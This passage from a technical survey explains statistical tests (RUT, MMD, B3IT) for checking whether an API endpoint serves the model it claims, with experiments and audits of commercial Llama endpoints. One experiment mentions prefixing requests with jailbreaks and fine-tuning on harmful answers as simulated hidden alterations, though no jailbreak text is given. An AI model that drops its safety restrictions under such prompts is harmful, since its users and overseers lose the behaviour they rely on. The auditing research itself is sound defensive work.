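In the yes-or-no example from the first section, the claimed model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. "Yes" ranks first and scores 0, while "no" ranks second and scores log 2, or 0.69. No local response scores lower than a "yes", and 70% tie with it, so its percentile is a random number between 0 and 0.7. A "no" scores higher than 70% of the local responses and ties with the rest, so its percentile is a random number between 0.7 and 1. If an endpoint serves the claimed model, 70% of its percentiles are spread evenly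 between 0 and 0.7 and the other 30% evenly between 0.7 and 1, which makes them uniform overall.

The altered endpoint returns "yes" only half the time, so half of its percentiles fall in the top 30%. With 100 prompts like this one and exact percentiles, the statistic averages 1.5, compared with 0.17 for an unaltered endpoint.

This argument requires the auditor to know the exact distribution of scores under P. With 100 local responses per prompt, the auditor has only an estimate, so the percentile is not quite uniform even for an honest endpoint. Without ties, it can only be 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. This hardly matters with 100 responses, but with only four, a fifth of an honest endpoint's percentiles would be exactly 0 and another fifth exactly 1. An audit of 100 prompts would then flag nearly every honest endpoint.

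A small correction removes the problem. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, a method for checking which model is behind a coding assistant, prove that the percentile

r = (a + U × (b + 1)) / (m + 1)

is exactly uniform for any number of local responses, as long as the auditor generates them the same way as the endpoint's, with one response per request. The extra 1 counts the endpoint's response as tied with itself. *API-TAIL* uses the same formula in its version of RUT. In the example with 37 lower scores and 10 ties, it changes the percentile from 0.420 to 0.421.

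Because log-rank uses the probability of each token given the ones before it, RUT can detect some changes that the Hamming kernel cannot. The endpoint in the previous section answers "Paris Italy" or "Rome France" where the claimed model answers "Paris France" or "Rome Italy", and its Hamming MMD is zero. But if the claimed model ranks "Italy" tenth after "Paris" and "France" tenth after "Rome", both wrong answers score higher than anything the claimed model produces. Every percentile is then 1, and the endpoint fails after a few prompts.

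### How Zhu and colleagues chose log-rank

Any rule that turns a response into a number will give an honest endpoint uniform percentiles. The choice of score affects only the power of the test, as the choice of kernel does for MMD. Zhu and colleagues compared five candidates:

- the log-likelihood, log P(y | x)
- the average place of the response's tokens, without the logarithm
- the log-rank
- the entropy, which measures how widely the local model spreads its probability over possible next tokens
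- the ratio of log-likelihood to log-rank, which other researchers had used to recognise machine-written text

They compared Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B with altered versions of each, using alterations that included quantization and hidden instructions. They ran 500 trials for each comparison. Each trial used 10 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, with 50 responses per prompt from each model. For each score they calculated the AUROC, the probability that a random response from one model scores higher than a random response from the other. A value of 0.5 means that the score cannot separate the two models. The AUROC for log-rank was consistently the furthest from 0.5.

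This is reasonable evidence for log-rank, but the selection has some weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues then evaluated RUT with the same three models and collection of prompts, so the results may slightly overstate how well the chosen score works. The AUROC also measures only whether one model's scores tend to be higher than the other's. If quantization spread the scores out without shifting them up or down, the AUROC could stay at 0.5, although the Cramér–von Mises test could still detect the difference. Zhu and colleagues also averaged the AUROC over the ten prompts in each trial, so a score that was too high on some prompts and too low on others would look useless.

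### Why uniform percentiles do not prove equality

Zhu and colleagues also argue from uniform percentiles back to equal models. If the percentiles for a prompt are uniform, the endpoint's scores have the same distribution as the reference model's. If, in addition, no two responses share a score, the responses must also have the same distribution.

Log-rank does not meet this second condition. Suppose the claimed model ranks "quite" first and "very" second as the opening word, and after either one ranks "good" first and "bad" second. "Quite bad" and "very good" then each contain one first-ranked token and one second-ranked token, so both score 0.35. An endpoint that replaced every "quite bad" with "very good" would still produce uniform percentiles. Far more texts share a score when responses are longer. For example, a 30-token response with 29 first-ranked tokens and one second-ranked token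 gets the same score wherever the second-ranked token appears.

Alphabetical order would satisfy the condition, since no two different texts have the same place in it. But the test would have very little power, because there is no reason to expect a quantized model's answers to shift towards the start or end of that order. The universal kernels have the same problem.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a score with both properties is generally infeasible. They settle for one that is "sufficiently discriminative", meaning that the two models' scores have different distributions whenever the models differ. This more or less assumes what the proof was supposed to establish, so the case for log-rank rests on the experiments.

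The other gap in the argument is more serious, I think it fair to say, for anyone planning an audit.

The proof applies to each prompt separately, but RUT takes only one endpoint response per prompt and pools the percentiles across prompts, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

Suppose an altered model answers factual questions in more predictable wording than the claimed model and creative requests in less predictable wording. In an extreme case, its percentiles for factual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and those for creative requests are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. If half the prompts are of each kind, the pooled percentiles are uniform. The statistic would average about 0.08, half the average for an honest endpoint, so this endpoint would be less likely to fail the test than an honest one. More prompts in the same proportions would not help the test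 detect the change.

MMD doesn't have this problem, because it squares the difference on each prompt before adding up the results. An auditor using RUT can run the test separately on factual and creative prompts, with a stricter threshold for each to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. But this only works if the auditor guesses the right way to divide the prompts beforehand.

Differences can also offset each other within a single prompt. Lu and colleagues found an example using their own percentile test, which works on the same principle. They compared the official 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B with the original model, run with its recommended settings for answering without step-by-step reasoning. At temperature 0.5, 13.3% of the percentiles were above 0.9, close to the 10% expected from uniform percentiles, but at temperature 1, 58.9% were above 0.9. An auditor who tested only at 0.5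 against that reference could easily have missed the 4-bit model, so Lu and colleagues combine the results from both temperatures.

They also describe a way to give each token its own percentile. The auditor arranges the vocabulary in a fixed order, adds up the probabilities of all the tokens before the one that the endpoint returned, and adds a random fraction of that token's own probability. For an honest endpoint, these values are uniform and independent of each other, and the auditor needs no local responses. The auditor could then distinguish "quite bad" from "very good", because each produces a different pair of values. But the auditor must know exactly how the provider samples tokens, and small numerical differences between the two machines add up. In an audit of 100 responses of 30 tokens each, a total variation distance of 0.0001 at each of the 3,000 tokens raises Lu and colleagues'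 upper bound on the false-alarm rate from 5% to 35%.

### Controlled experiments

Zhu and colleagues compared RUT with MMD and a simpler baseline, giving each test 100 calls to the simulated endpoint. Most prompts came from WildChat, and responses were sampled at temperature 0.5 with a limit of 30 tokens. RUT used 100 prompts, with one endpoint response and 100 local responses for each. MMD used 10 prompts with 10 responses for each, the character-level Hamming kernel and 500 permutations. The baseline was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares two sets of numbers by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. It used the same log-rank scores as RUT but pooled them over all prompts without converting them to percentiles.

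The simulated provider answered some requests with the claimed model and the rest with an altered one. Zhu and colleagues varied the substitution rate, the share of requests answered by the altered model, from 0 to 1. They estimated the test's power from 500 simulated audits and averaged the power over all the rates. This average is the power AUC, the area under the curve of power against substitution rate. At the 5% significance level, a test that cannot distinguish the two models scores about 0.05. A test that always detects substitution at rates above 0.4, but never at lower rates, would score about 0.6.

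The table gives the power AUC for quantized models.

| Altered model | RUT | MMD | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |

RUT's lead is large for 4-bit Gemma, moderate for 4-bit Mistral and very small for 4-bit Llama. None of the tests reliably detected 8-bit Gemma or Mistral. Gao and colleagues had also failed to detect 8-bit Gemma-2 9B using the Hamming kernel. RUT uses quite different information and did no better, so the likely reason is that 8-bit compression hardly changes the model's output, rather than a weakness of the kernel.

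Hidden instructions were much easier to detect. Zhu and colleagues began the user's request with one of three jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model drop its safety restrictions. Across the six combinations of jailbreak and model, RUT's power AUC was between 0.858 and 0.895, and MMD's was between 0.753 and 0.816. A power AUC as high as RUT's means that the test flags most audits even when only a minority of responses come from the jailbroken model.

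The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B on 500 examples of either ordinary instructions or harmful questions and answers. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. RUT had a higher power AUC than the other tests throughout and detected changes within the first pass through the data, or about 16 training steps. It also detected the harmless training, so an auditor can't tell from a rejection whether the provider made the model dangerous.

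RUT also performed best when the provider swapped the whole model for another, in pairwise comparisons of five models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. On programming and mathematics prompts, where the altered models were again quantized, it performed best in six of eight cases. It was also more sensitive than the other tests to a wrong temperature or top-p setting. Zhu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a buyer who asks for particular settings should get them, but the auditor must match every setting before attributing a difference to the weights.

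### How fair the comparison is

All three tests made the same number of calls to the endpoint, but RUT used much more information from the local model. It used 10,000 local responses per audit, against 100 for MMD, as well as the local model's token probabilities, which MMD does not use. This is sensible if endpoint calls are limited. Zhu and colleagues generated their 10,000 responses of 30 tokens each, or 300,000 tokens, on a single graphics card, but a model with hundreds of billions of weights would need more computation. An auditor can reuse the local responses for every endpoint advertised as serving the same model, if the prompts stay the same.

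Zhu and colleagues also put MMD at a disadvantage by giving it only 10 prompts and 100 responses, compared with 25 prompts and 250 responses in Gao and colleagues' audits. *KBF* (2026), a fingerprinting method, used the larger size for its MMD baseline. Zhu and colleagues also compared characters, which greatly reduces MMD's power on small models. Anyone who can run RUT has the model's tokenizer, though, and could split the endpoint's text into tokens. A comparison with token-level MMD and more local responses would show how much of RUT's lead comes from using percentiles.

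Whatever the result of such a rerun, RUT would still have the advantage of needing only one endpoint response per prompt. MMD needs at least two because it compares responses from the same source to the same prompt. With RUT, an auditor can therefore spread 100 calls over 100 different prompts, which makes the verdict depend less on which prompts are sampled and may make the audit look more like ordinary traffic.

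The KS baseline is too conservative to show much about RUT's advantage. When Zhu and colleagues ran the unaltered models on a different type of graphics card, KS flagged between 0% and 0.4% of audits, although a test at the 5% level should flag about 5% of honest endpoints. This is probably because the standard formula assumes two independent sets of scores, and so allows for one set happening to come from harder prompts. Both sets came from the same 100 prompts, so they matched more closely than the formula assumes. Setting the threshold by simulation would correct this and give KS more power. Even with the standard threshold, KS was only 0.004 to 0.022 behind RUT on hidden jailbreaks, so converting scores to percentiles may add little when the change to the model is large.

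RUT flagged 5.8% to 9.4% of the audits on the other graphics card, and MMD flagged 8.4% to 14.2%. Either the change of hardware altered the outputs slightly or the tests raise somewhat more false alarms than they should. In either case, MMD's apparent lead over RUT on 8-bit Llama is weak evidence that it is the better test there, because its power AUC was 0.158, barely above the 0.142 rate at which it flagged unaltered Llama on the other card.

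In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried RUT on newer models, against providers that secretly lengthen a model's answers to bill for more tokens. With 20 questions per audit, RUT had an average power AUC of 0.717 over four models and five ways of lengthening the answers. It did worst, at 0.46, when the provider put a short prefix in front of each request to Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues' own test, which compares the lengths of answers with and without a request for more detail, averaged 0.851. It needs no local model, but it makes two calls per question and checks only for lengthening.

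*API-TAIL* reported much less favourable results. Like MMD, RUT had no power when another model answered a tenth of the requests and the threshold allowed for legitimate configurations, even with 200 calls.

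## How many queries a test needs

In the yes-or-no example, about 50 questions give a 90% chance of flagging an endpoint that answers "yes" 50% of the time instead of 70%. The auditor needs about 190 questions if the endpoint answers "yes" 60% of the time, and about 750 if it answers "yes" 65% of the time. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of questions needed, because the chance variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

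### The size of the difference

MMD follows the same rule, but it is a squared measure, so halving the difference between two sets of probabilities cuts it to a quarter. In the example, the MMD falls from 0.08 to 0.02, and the number of answers the auditor needs for an even chance of flagging the endpoint rises from about 40 on each side to about 160. The required sample size is therefore inversely proportional to the MMD rather than to its square.

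For RUT, Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of prompts is inversely proportional to

ω∞² = ∫₀¹ (F(r) − r)² dr,

where F(r) is the probability that the endpoint's percentile is at most r. For an honest endpoint F(r) = r, so the integral is zero. For the altered endpoint in the example it is 0.013. The test statistic then averages about 0.17 plus 0.013 for each prompt, and it reaches the 5% threshold of 0.46 at about 22 prompts. If the difference were half as large, this would take about 88.

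By the same arithmetic, if a provider sends only a tenth of requests to another model, the auditor needs about a hundred times as many questions. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% has a much smaller effect, raising the 50 questions in the first example to about 73.

An auditor can't work out the sample size in advance without some idea of how the endpoint might differ from the claimed model. The practical course is to choose the smallest change worth catching, such as 8-bit storage, and simulate audits of it on a local copy.

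### Prompts and completion length

Gao and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 1 to 100, with an average of ten completions per prompt from both the API and the reference distribution. The Hamming test's power rose with the number of prompts, partly because the number of API calls also rose, from 10 to 1,000.

With a fixed budget, the auditor has to choose between more prompts and more answers to each. Because MMD only compares answers to the same prompt, the chance variation in its average over m prompts, with k answers each, is roughly proportional to 1/(k√m). Suppose an auditor who uses 25 prompts with 10 answers each can now make four times as many calls. Using 100 prompts with 10 answers each would halve the chance variation, while getting 40 answers to each of the original 25 prompts would cut it to a quarter.

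Repeating prompts is the better choice only if the change affects all prompts about equally, and it usually doesn't. The Hamming test caught 8-bit Llama-3 8B far more often in French than in English, so an auditor who used every query on a few English prompts would probably miss the change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a 2026 paper by Chauvin and five co-authors, reports an experiment with a different statistic in which sampling five prompts ten times each detected more than sampling one prompt fifty times. RUT avoids the choice by taking one response per prompt.

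Lengthening completions increases a test's power less dependably than adding queries. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a 250-token completion does not count as 250 independent observations. Longer completions also cost more, because providers charge by the token. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports that its test's accuracy did not rise steadily with response length, whereas additional independent queries did add evidence.

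In Gao and colleagues' simulations for their commercial audit, the effect of completion length is hard to separate from that of the task. Their test never flagged a watermarked Llama-3.1 8B on 50-token Wikipedia continuations. On 250-token completions, it flagged the same model 85% of the time for programming tasks but only 38% of the time for chat instructions.

### Paid calls and local computation

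An auditor pays for every call to the endpoint, and the provider may notice a long run of calls. Sampling locally takes only computing time, so the auditor may want to make up for a small number of calls with a large reference sample.

Enlarging the reference sample helps MMD only a little. Gao and colleagues held the endpoint's sample at 250 completions and increased the reference sample from 250 to 10,000. Power rose slightly for every test they tried, with the largest gain for a classical test that sums the absolute differences in how often each completion occurs.

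Enlarging the reference sample has a limited effect because the chance variation in the MMD is proportional to 1/n + 1/M, where n is the number of endpoint answers and M is the number of reference answers. If the two samples start out equal in size, even an unlimited reference sample removes at most half of this variation. In the one-token example, it would reduce the endpoint answers needed for an even chance from 40 to 20. Any further reduction in the variation requires more calls to the endpoint.

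RUT depends much more on local computation, because each paid call needs its own reference distribution. The 100 local responses per prompt that Zhu and colleagues used are enough to estimate each endpoint response's percentile to within a few points. Sampling more local responses would make these percentiles more precise but would not produce more of them.

The API calls cost little. Gao and colleagues' most expensive endpoint, Llama-3 70B on Microsoft's Azure, cost $0.14 to audit with Wikipedia prompts and $0.93 with chat instructions. They estimate that an audit with five times as many samples would still cost less than $5. *API-TAIL*'s own test scores the endpoint's responses with a local copy of the model. For this test, 200 requests cost less than $0.16, and scoring took about two minutes on one graphics card for 30-token responses and about eight minutes for responses of up to 400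 tokens.

Tests that use single-token answers cost even less. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a fingerprint built from one-word tasks in four languages. Trying it on 165 models took about 326,000 requests and cost less than $35. The paper reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a test wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects the genuine model. This rate was 10.6% with about 120 queries and 7.3% with the full set of tasks. The additional tasks therefore improved accuracy only slightly, even though telling whole models apart is fairly easy.

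### When the next token is nearly certain

Zhu and colleagues also analyse RUT's sample size for an idealised language model in which the token with rank k has probability k^(−α)/ζ(α). Here α is greater than 1, and the constant ζ(α) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This resembles Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank.

The exponent α sets how concentrated the distribution is. At α = 2 the top token has probability 0.61, and at α = 10 it has probability 0.999. A distribution has a heavy tail when unlikely tokens share much of the probability, which happens here when α is close to 1. Zhu and colleagues reverse the term's meaning by calling very large α "extreme heavy-tailedness".

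Their main theorem concerns a provider that changes α by a small amount ε without changing the order of the tokens. For RUT to keep a fixed chance of missing the change, the number of prompts must grow in proportion to

- (α − 1)²/ε² when α is close to 1
- α⁵/ε² when α is large.

In both expressions, the number of prompts needed varies with the inverse square of the shift, so detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many prompts. Both also imply that the same shift is much harder to detect when the model gives nearly all the probability to one next token. The theorem gives only rates of growth, so an auditor can't use it to calculate how many prompts a test needs.

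The fifth power is also too optimistic. The proof replaces the sum over ranks with a smooth curve that is accurate only for high ranks, but when α is large, nearly every token has rank 1. The integral ω∞² is easy to calculate directly for one-token responses. The table gives the number of prompts at which RUT's average statistic reaches the 5% threshold when α rises by 0.1.

| α | Probability of the top token | Prompts needed |
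|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | about 600 |
| 5 | 0.96 | about 130,000 |
| 10 | 0.999 | about 200 million |

Between α = 5 and α = 10, the requirement grows about 1,500 times, where the fifth power would give 32.

Another theorem covers a provider that reorders tokens by drawing one at random from the model's distribution and swapping its probability with that of the top token. When α is close to 1, a fixed number of prompts is enough, because the swap usually changes the top token. When α is large, the draw nearly always picks the top token itself, so nothing changes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the number of prompts needed grows as 2^α. Calculating ω∞² directly gives faster growth, 4^α.

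No real model behaves like this. Its distribution changes from one position to the next, and quantization does not simply shift one exponent. RUT also averages its score over as many as 30 tokens, some nearly certain and others with many plausible alternatives. The analysis still explains why the less certain positions supply most of the evidence, and why a prompt with one obvious answer is a poor use of a call. At an ordinary temperature, at least, an auditor should prefer prompts with several plausible answers.

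### Temperature and tied tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* makes a rather different recommendation for very low temperatures. Its analysis assumes a small change to the model's weights and considers only the first token of the response.

Let v be the list of rates at which the raw scores of the possible tokens move as the weights change. The strength of the evidence from one query is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which in squared form is

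SNR² = Var(v) / T².

Var(v) is the variance of v over tokens drawn with the model's own probabilities at temperature T. If every score moves by the same amount, the variance is zero and the output doesn't change. For a weight change of size ε, the best possible test at the 5% level needs about 8.6/(ε² × SNR²) queries to reach 90% power. That test requires the exact probabilities before and after the change, so a real auditor needs more queries.

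Lowering the temperature has opposing effects on SNR². Dividing by a smaller T² magnifies any movement in the scores, but the model also chooses its top token more often, which reduces the variance. If there are only two tokens, one with probability p, and the gap between their scores moves at rate 1, SNR² is p(1 − p)/T². The table compares the yes-or-no prompt, whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at T = 1, with a prompt whose two tokens have equal scores.

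| Temperature | SNR², 0.7 and 0.3 at T = 1 | SNR², tied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 6.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 0.00002 | 100 |

The two prompts are about equally useful at temperature 1. Detecting a 0.1 change in the gap between the scores takes about 4,100 queries on the yes-or-no prompt and 3,400 on the tied one. At temperature 0.1, the tied prompt needs about 35 queries, while the yes-or-no prompt needs tens of thousands.

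The paper proves that this split is general. As the temperature approaches zero, SNR² falls to zero if a single token has the highest score. If two or more tokens tie for the highest score, SNR² grows without limit for almost every direction in which the weights could move, because even a slight difference between the tied scores then determines which token the model outputs. The result applies to small changes in the weights. A large change can replace the top token, and then even greedy decoding reveals it.

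Exact ties between scores are fairly common in practice, although they should almost never occur when scores can take any value. The researchers suggest that ties occur because computers round scores to a limited number of digits, which can make nearby values equal, and because small variations between runs can tip a near-tie either way.

### Finding ties and watching them

The paper builds on this result with a method called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token. The auditor finds border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one first token. If two tokens are equally likely, three tries will reveal both 75% of the time, and two tries 50% of the time. The researchers calculate that stopping at three takes the fewest queries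 per border input found, unless more than three quarters of candidate prompts have ties.

The auditor then samples each border input 50 times and records which tokens appear. To check the endpoint later, the auditor sends the same prompts again. In the simplest version of the test, any token that appears in one set of answers but not the other counts as a change. If k tokens tie, the probability of flagging an unchanged endpoint on one prompt is at most

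k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂,

where n₁ is the number of original samples and n₂ the number of later ones. With two tied tokens, 50 original samples and 10 later ones, this is 0.2%. With three later ones it is 25%, since three fair coin tosses come out the same a quarter of the time.

The researchers still used three later samples, but took them from each of five prompts. They also replaced the simple rule with the total variation distance between the original and later token frequencies, averaged over the five prompts. If each prompt has two equally likely tokens, the average should be about 0.25 for an unchanged endpoint and 0.5 for one that now always gives the same token. Fifteen one-token answers are usually enough to distinguish the two cases.

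B3IT was tested on TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered models that Chauvin and colleagues built for their work on log probabilities. It covered nine models with up to 9 billion weights. The models were altered by fine-tuning, by adding random noise to the weights, or by pruning, which sets some weights to zero. The measure was the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

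B3IT scored 0.90 at a cost equivalent to $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. At the same cost, the best earlier method that used only text, the MMD test run at temperature zero, scored 0.61. It reached 0.88 only at $67 a year, about thirty times the cost. B3IT scored 0.87 on models fine-tuned for a single step, and it came close to the method that tracks log probabilities.

These scores average over all possible thresholds, so they do not measure power at a 5% false-alarm rate. The alterations did not include quantization, though rounding every weight to 4 bits should change the model more than one step of fine-tuning does.

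### Ties on commercial endpoints

The researchers next looked for border inputs on 131 inexpensive endpoints on OpenRouter, covering 78 models and 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints and at least five on 66%. Doubling the number of prompts raised the first figure to 76%, and including endpoints that always reason before answering raised it to 78%. They could not search two Amazon endpoints because these hide the model's reasoning, and therefore its first token.

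Whether an auditor finds ties depends on the provider as well as the model. DeepSeek's own endpoint for DeepSeek-V3.2 showed none in 6,000 requests, while four other companies' endpoints for the same model each showed dozens. An endpoint would never show a tie if it always broke ties the same way and ran on hardware that gave identical results every time.

The live trial used an earlier set of 93 endpoints. The researchers found ties on 53 of them, including endpoints for closed models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and checked these 53 once a day for 23 days. To rule out brief fluctuations, they counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's records confirmed one of the changes, showing that on 29 January 2026 the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3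 to Ministral-3-14B. The researchers suspect that similar replacements caused the changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at two other companies, but they have no confirmation.

Setting up the test cost less than half a cent per endpoint. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year, compared with about $1,200 for Gao and colleagues' $0.14 audit run at the same frequency. Frequent checks matter because faults can go unnoticed for a long time. The paper cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

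### What B3IT gives up

B3IT compares an endpoint with its own past, so it misses a provider that was already serving the wrong model on the auditor's first visit. Using a trusted copy of the model as the reference would not easily solve this, because ties evidently depend on numerical details that differ even between companies running the same weights. If a prompt is a border input on one provider's endpoint, the odds that it is also one on another provider's endpoint for the same model are only 2.4 times as high as they would otherwise be. For endpoints serving different models, the odds are 1.07 times as high, which is almost no relationship. A missing tie is therefore poor evidence that a provider is serving the wrong model.

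The same sensitivity means that new hardware or a software update may trigger an alarm. B3IT also can't show whether the change made the answers worse, because it examines one token at a time on prompts that no customer would send. MMD and RUT need hundreds of longer responses, but they can compare the endpoint with the model the customer is paying for. To limit the number of queries, an auditor could run one of them only at the start and whenever B3IT raises an alarm.

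## Audits of commercial endpoints

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues used the MMD test to compare 31 commercial endpoints with the weights that Meta had published. The endpoints claimed to serve the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, and they came from nine providers: Amazon Bedrock, Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Groq, Perplexity, Replicate and Together. Eleven of the endpoints failed. Newer models have since replaced these four, and the results don't show what the same companies serve today. The audit is still the most complete example of an equality test on real providers.

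### The design of the 2024 audit

Every endpoint received 25 Wikipedia fragments to continue, with a limit of 50 tokens. The 8B models also received 20 programming tasks from HumanEval and 20 instructions from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot dialogues, with a limit of 250 tokens. For each set of prompts, the auditors collected ten completions per prompt on average from the endpoint and the same number from the reference. They compared characters rather than tokens. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

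Gao and colleagues also had to guess how the providers wrapped each prompt. The standard chat template for Llama-3.1 inserts the current date, but the prompt lengths that the endpoints reported fit the older Llama-3 template instead, so they used the older one for both generations. With the standard template, they would have been comparing answers to two different prompts and might have failed providers because of that difference. By October 2024, Together had switched to the template with the date, so anyone repeating the audit would have had to switch too.

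Gao and colleagues repeated each test on ten samples at a 1% significance level and failed the endpoint if at least five of the ten tests rejected it. If the samples are independent and each test has a 1% chance of rejecting an honest endpoint, that endpoint would fail about once in 40 million audits. The high threshold was useful because the test's false positive rate was sometimes higher than 1%. On the programming tasks, the test rejected the 32-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B 10% of the time when the reference was the same model. Even at that rate, an honest endpoint would fail only about one audit in 600.

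### Two honest references

Gao and colleagues counted a model as honestly served at either 32-bit (fp32) or 16-bit (fp16) precision. They tested each endpoint against a reference at each precision and rejected it only if both p-values were below 1%.

An endpoint fails under this rule only if both tests reject it, so the second test does not add to an honest endpoint's chance of failing, as it would if one rejection were enough. If the endpoint serves the 16-bit version, the test against the 16-bit reference rejects it at most 1% of the time, and the two tests cannot both reject it more often than that. The same argument covers an endpoint that serves the 32-bit version.

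The disadvantage of using two references is that an altered endpoint passes the test if its sample looks close enough to either one. With two references and a 1% significance level, the character-level test detected 8-bit storage of Llama-3 8B on the Wikipedia prompts only 7% of the time, down from 30% with one reference and a 5% level. Its detection rate fell to 9% for 4-bit storage and 30% for a watermark. The stricter significance level accounts for some of this loss.

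Using three sets of prompts gives an endpoint that serves the model it claims more chances to fail. For the overall verdict on the 8B models, Gao and colleagues therefore tested each set at a third of the 1% significance level and counted an endpoint as failing if it failed on any set.

### Which endpoints failed

The table gives the overall rejection rate for each endpoint. The last two rows show the results of the same procedure on the auditors' own copies of the models.

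| Provider | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3 70B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| Groq | 1% | 75% | 0% | 59% |
| Fireworks | 0% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Replicate | 2% | – | 48% | – |
| Azure | 2% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Deepinfra | 1% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Together | 1% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Anyscale | 2% | – | – | – |
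| Local copy, 8-bit | 0% | 12% | 100% | 92% |
| Local copy, 32-bit | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Amazon and Perplexity failed on all four models, Groq on both versions of Llama-3.1, and Fireworks on Llama-3.1 8B. Most of these verdicts are clear, but Amazon's Llama-3 70B is borderline because a separate set of results in the same paper puts its rejection rate at 32%, which would be a pass.

Replicate's Llama-3 70B passed the audit with a failure rate of 48%, just under the 50% cutoff. It still almost certainly differs from the reference, since the auditors' own 32-bit copy never failed. The cutoff separates differences that a sample of 250 completions usually reveals from those it usually misses, so Replicate's endpoint would probably have failed with a larger sample.

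The 8-bit row shows that some of the passes are weak evidence, since any provider could have served Llama-3 8B at 8 bits and passed. For the 70B models, a pass is good evidence against the particular 8-bit method that the auditors simulated, but not against every kind of compression. Together disclosed that it used quantization and still passed on all four models. Its Llama-3.1 samples came from "turbo" endpoints, the only ones it offered at the time, and if those were quantized, the test did not detect it.

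Another caveat about Together's results is that Percy Liang, one of the three auditors, co-founded the company. The paper discloses this and states that Liang did the work as a Stanford researcher and that no provider learned of the results before publication. The team released its data and code, so others can check the verdicts.

### How far the endpoints were from the reference

A rejection rate depends on the sample size as well as the size of the difference, so Gao and colleagues also estimated the MMD itself, using 100 completions per prompt. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B had an estimated MMD of 0.03 from the 32-bit reference. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was about as far from Llama-3 8B, and OLMo 7B, an unrelated open model, was slightly farther, at 0.04.

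This does not mean that Perplexity was serving another company's model. The published samples suggest that its endpoint gave less varied answers than the reference. One prompt asked the model to continue a passage about a book of interviews with people from horror films. All three of Perplexity's sample answers named the same publisher and year, St. Martin's Press in 1988, while the reference's answers varied. A temperature below the requested 1 would have this effect without any change to the weights. A lower temperature would not easily explain why the company's Llama-3.1 8B solved only 6% of the programming tasks, against 67% for the 32-bit reference, so something else was probably wrong too.

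The auditors could not run Llama-3.1 405B themselves because of its size, so they compared four providers' endpoints with each other. They found smaller differences than for the older Llama models. Such a comparison can detect an endpoint that differs from the others, but not a fault that all the providers share.

### Endpoints tested with RUT

Zhu and colleagues compared RUT with MMD on four endpoints, using a local copy of each model as the reference. As in their simulations, they made 100 calls per audit and tested at the 5% significance level. The table shows how often each test rejected equality. The figures in brackets are for the same model run locally on another type of graphics card, a setup that should count as honest.

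| Endpoint | RUT | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Nebius | 0.962 (0.094) | 0.944 (0.142) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Novita | 0.988 (0.094) | 0.996 (0.142) |
| Mistral-7B, Hugging Face | 0.188 (0.058) | 1.000 (0.138) |
| Gemma-2-9B, Nebius | 0.312 (0.060) | 0.432 (0.084) |

Both tests clearly rejected the two Llama endpoints. Zhu and colleagues also used a 50% rule, so they counted Gemma on Nebius as showing no significant difference. But both tests rejected that endpoint about five times as often as they rejected the local copy. As with Replicate, the more likely explanation is a real difference that is too small for 100 calls to detect reliably.

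The tests gave different results for Mistral on Hugging Face. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a space that the local model produced at the start of each response and the endpoint left out. The missing space put every later character out of alignment in the Hamming kernel's comparison. When they restored it, MMD's rejection rate fell from 1.00 to 0.211.

MMD's rejections were correct, since the endpoint's text differed from the reference every time. But the difference had nothing to do with the model, and almost no customer would care about it. It also produced the highest rejection rate in the comparison, above both Llama endpoints. An auditor who finds a rejection rate of 1.00 should therefore read some of the responses side by side before drawing any conclusion, and perhaps remove leading spaces before running the test.

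### Resellers of closed models

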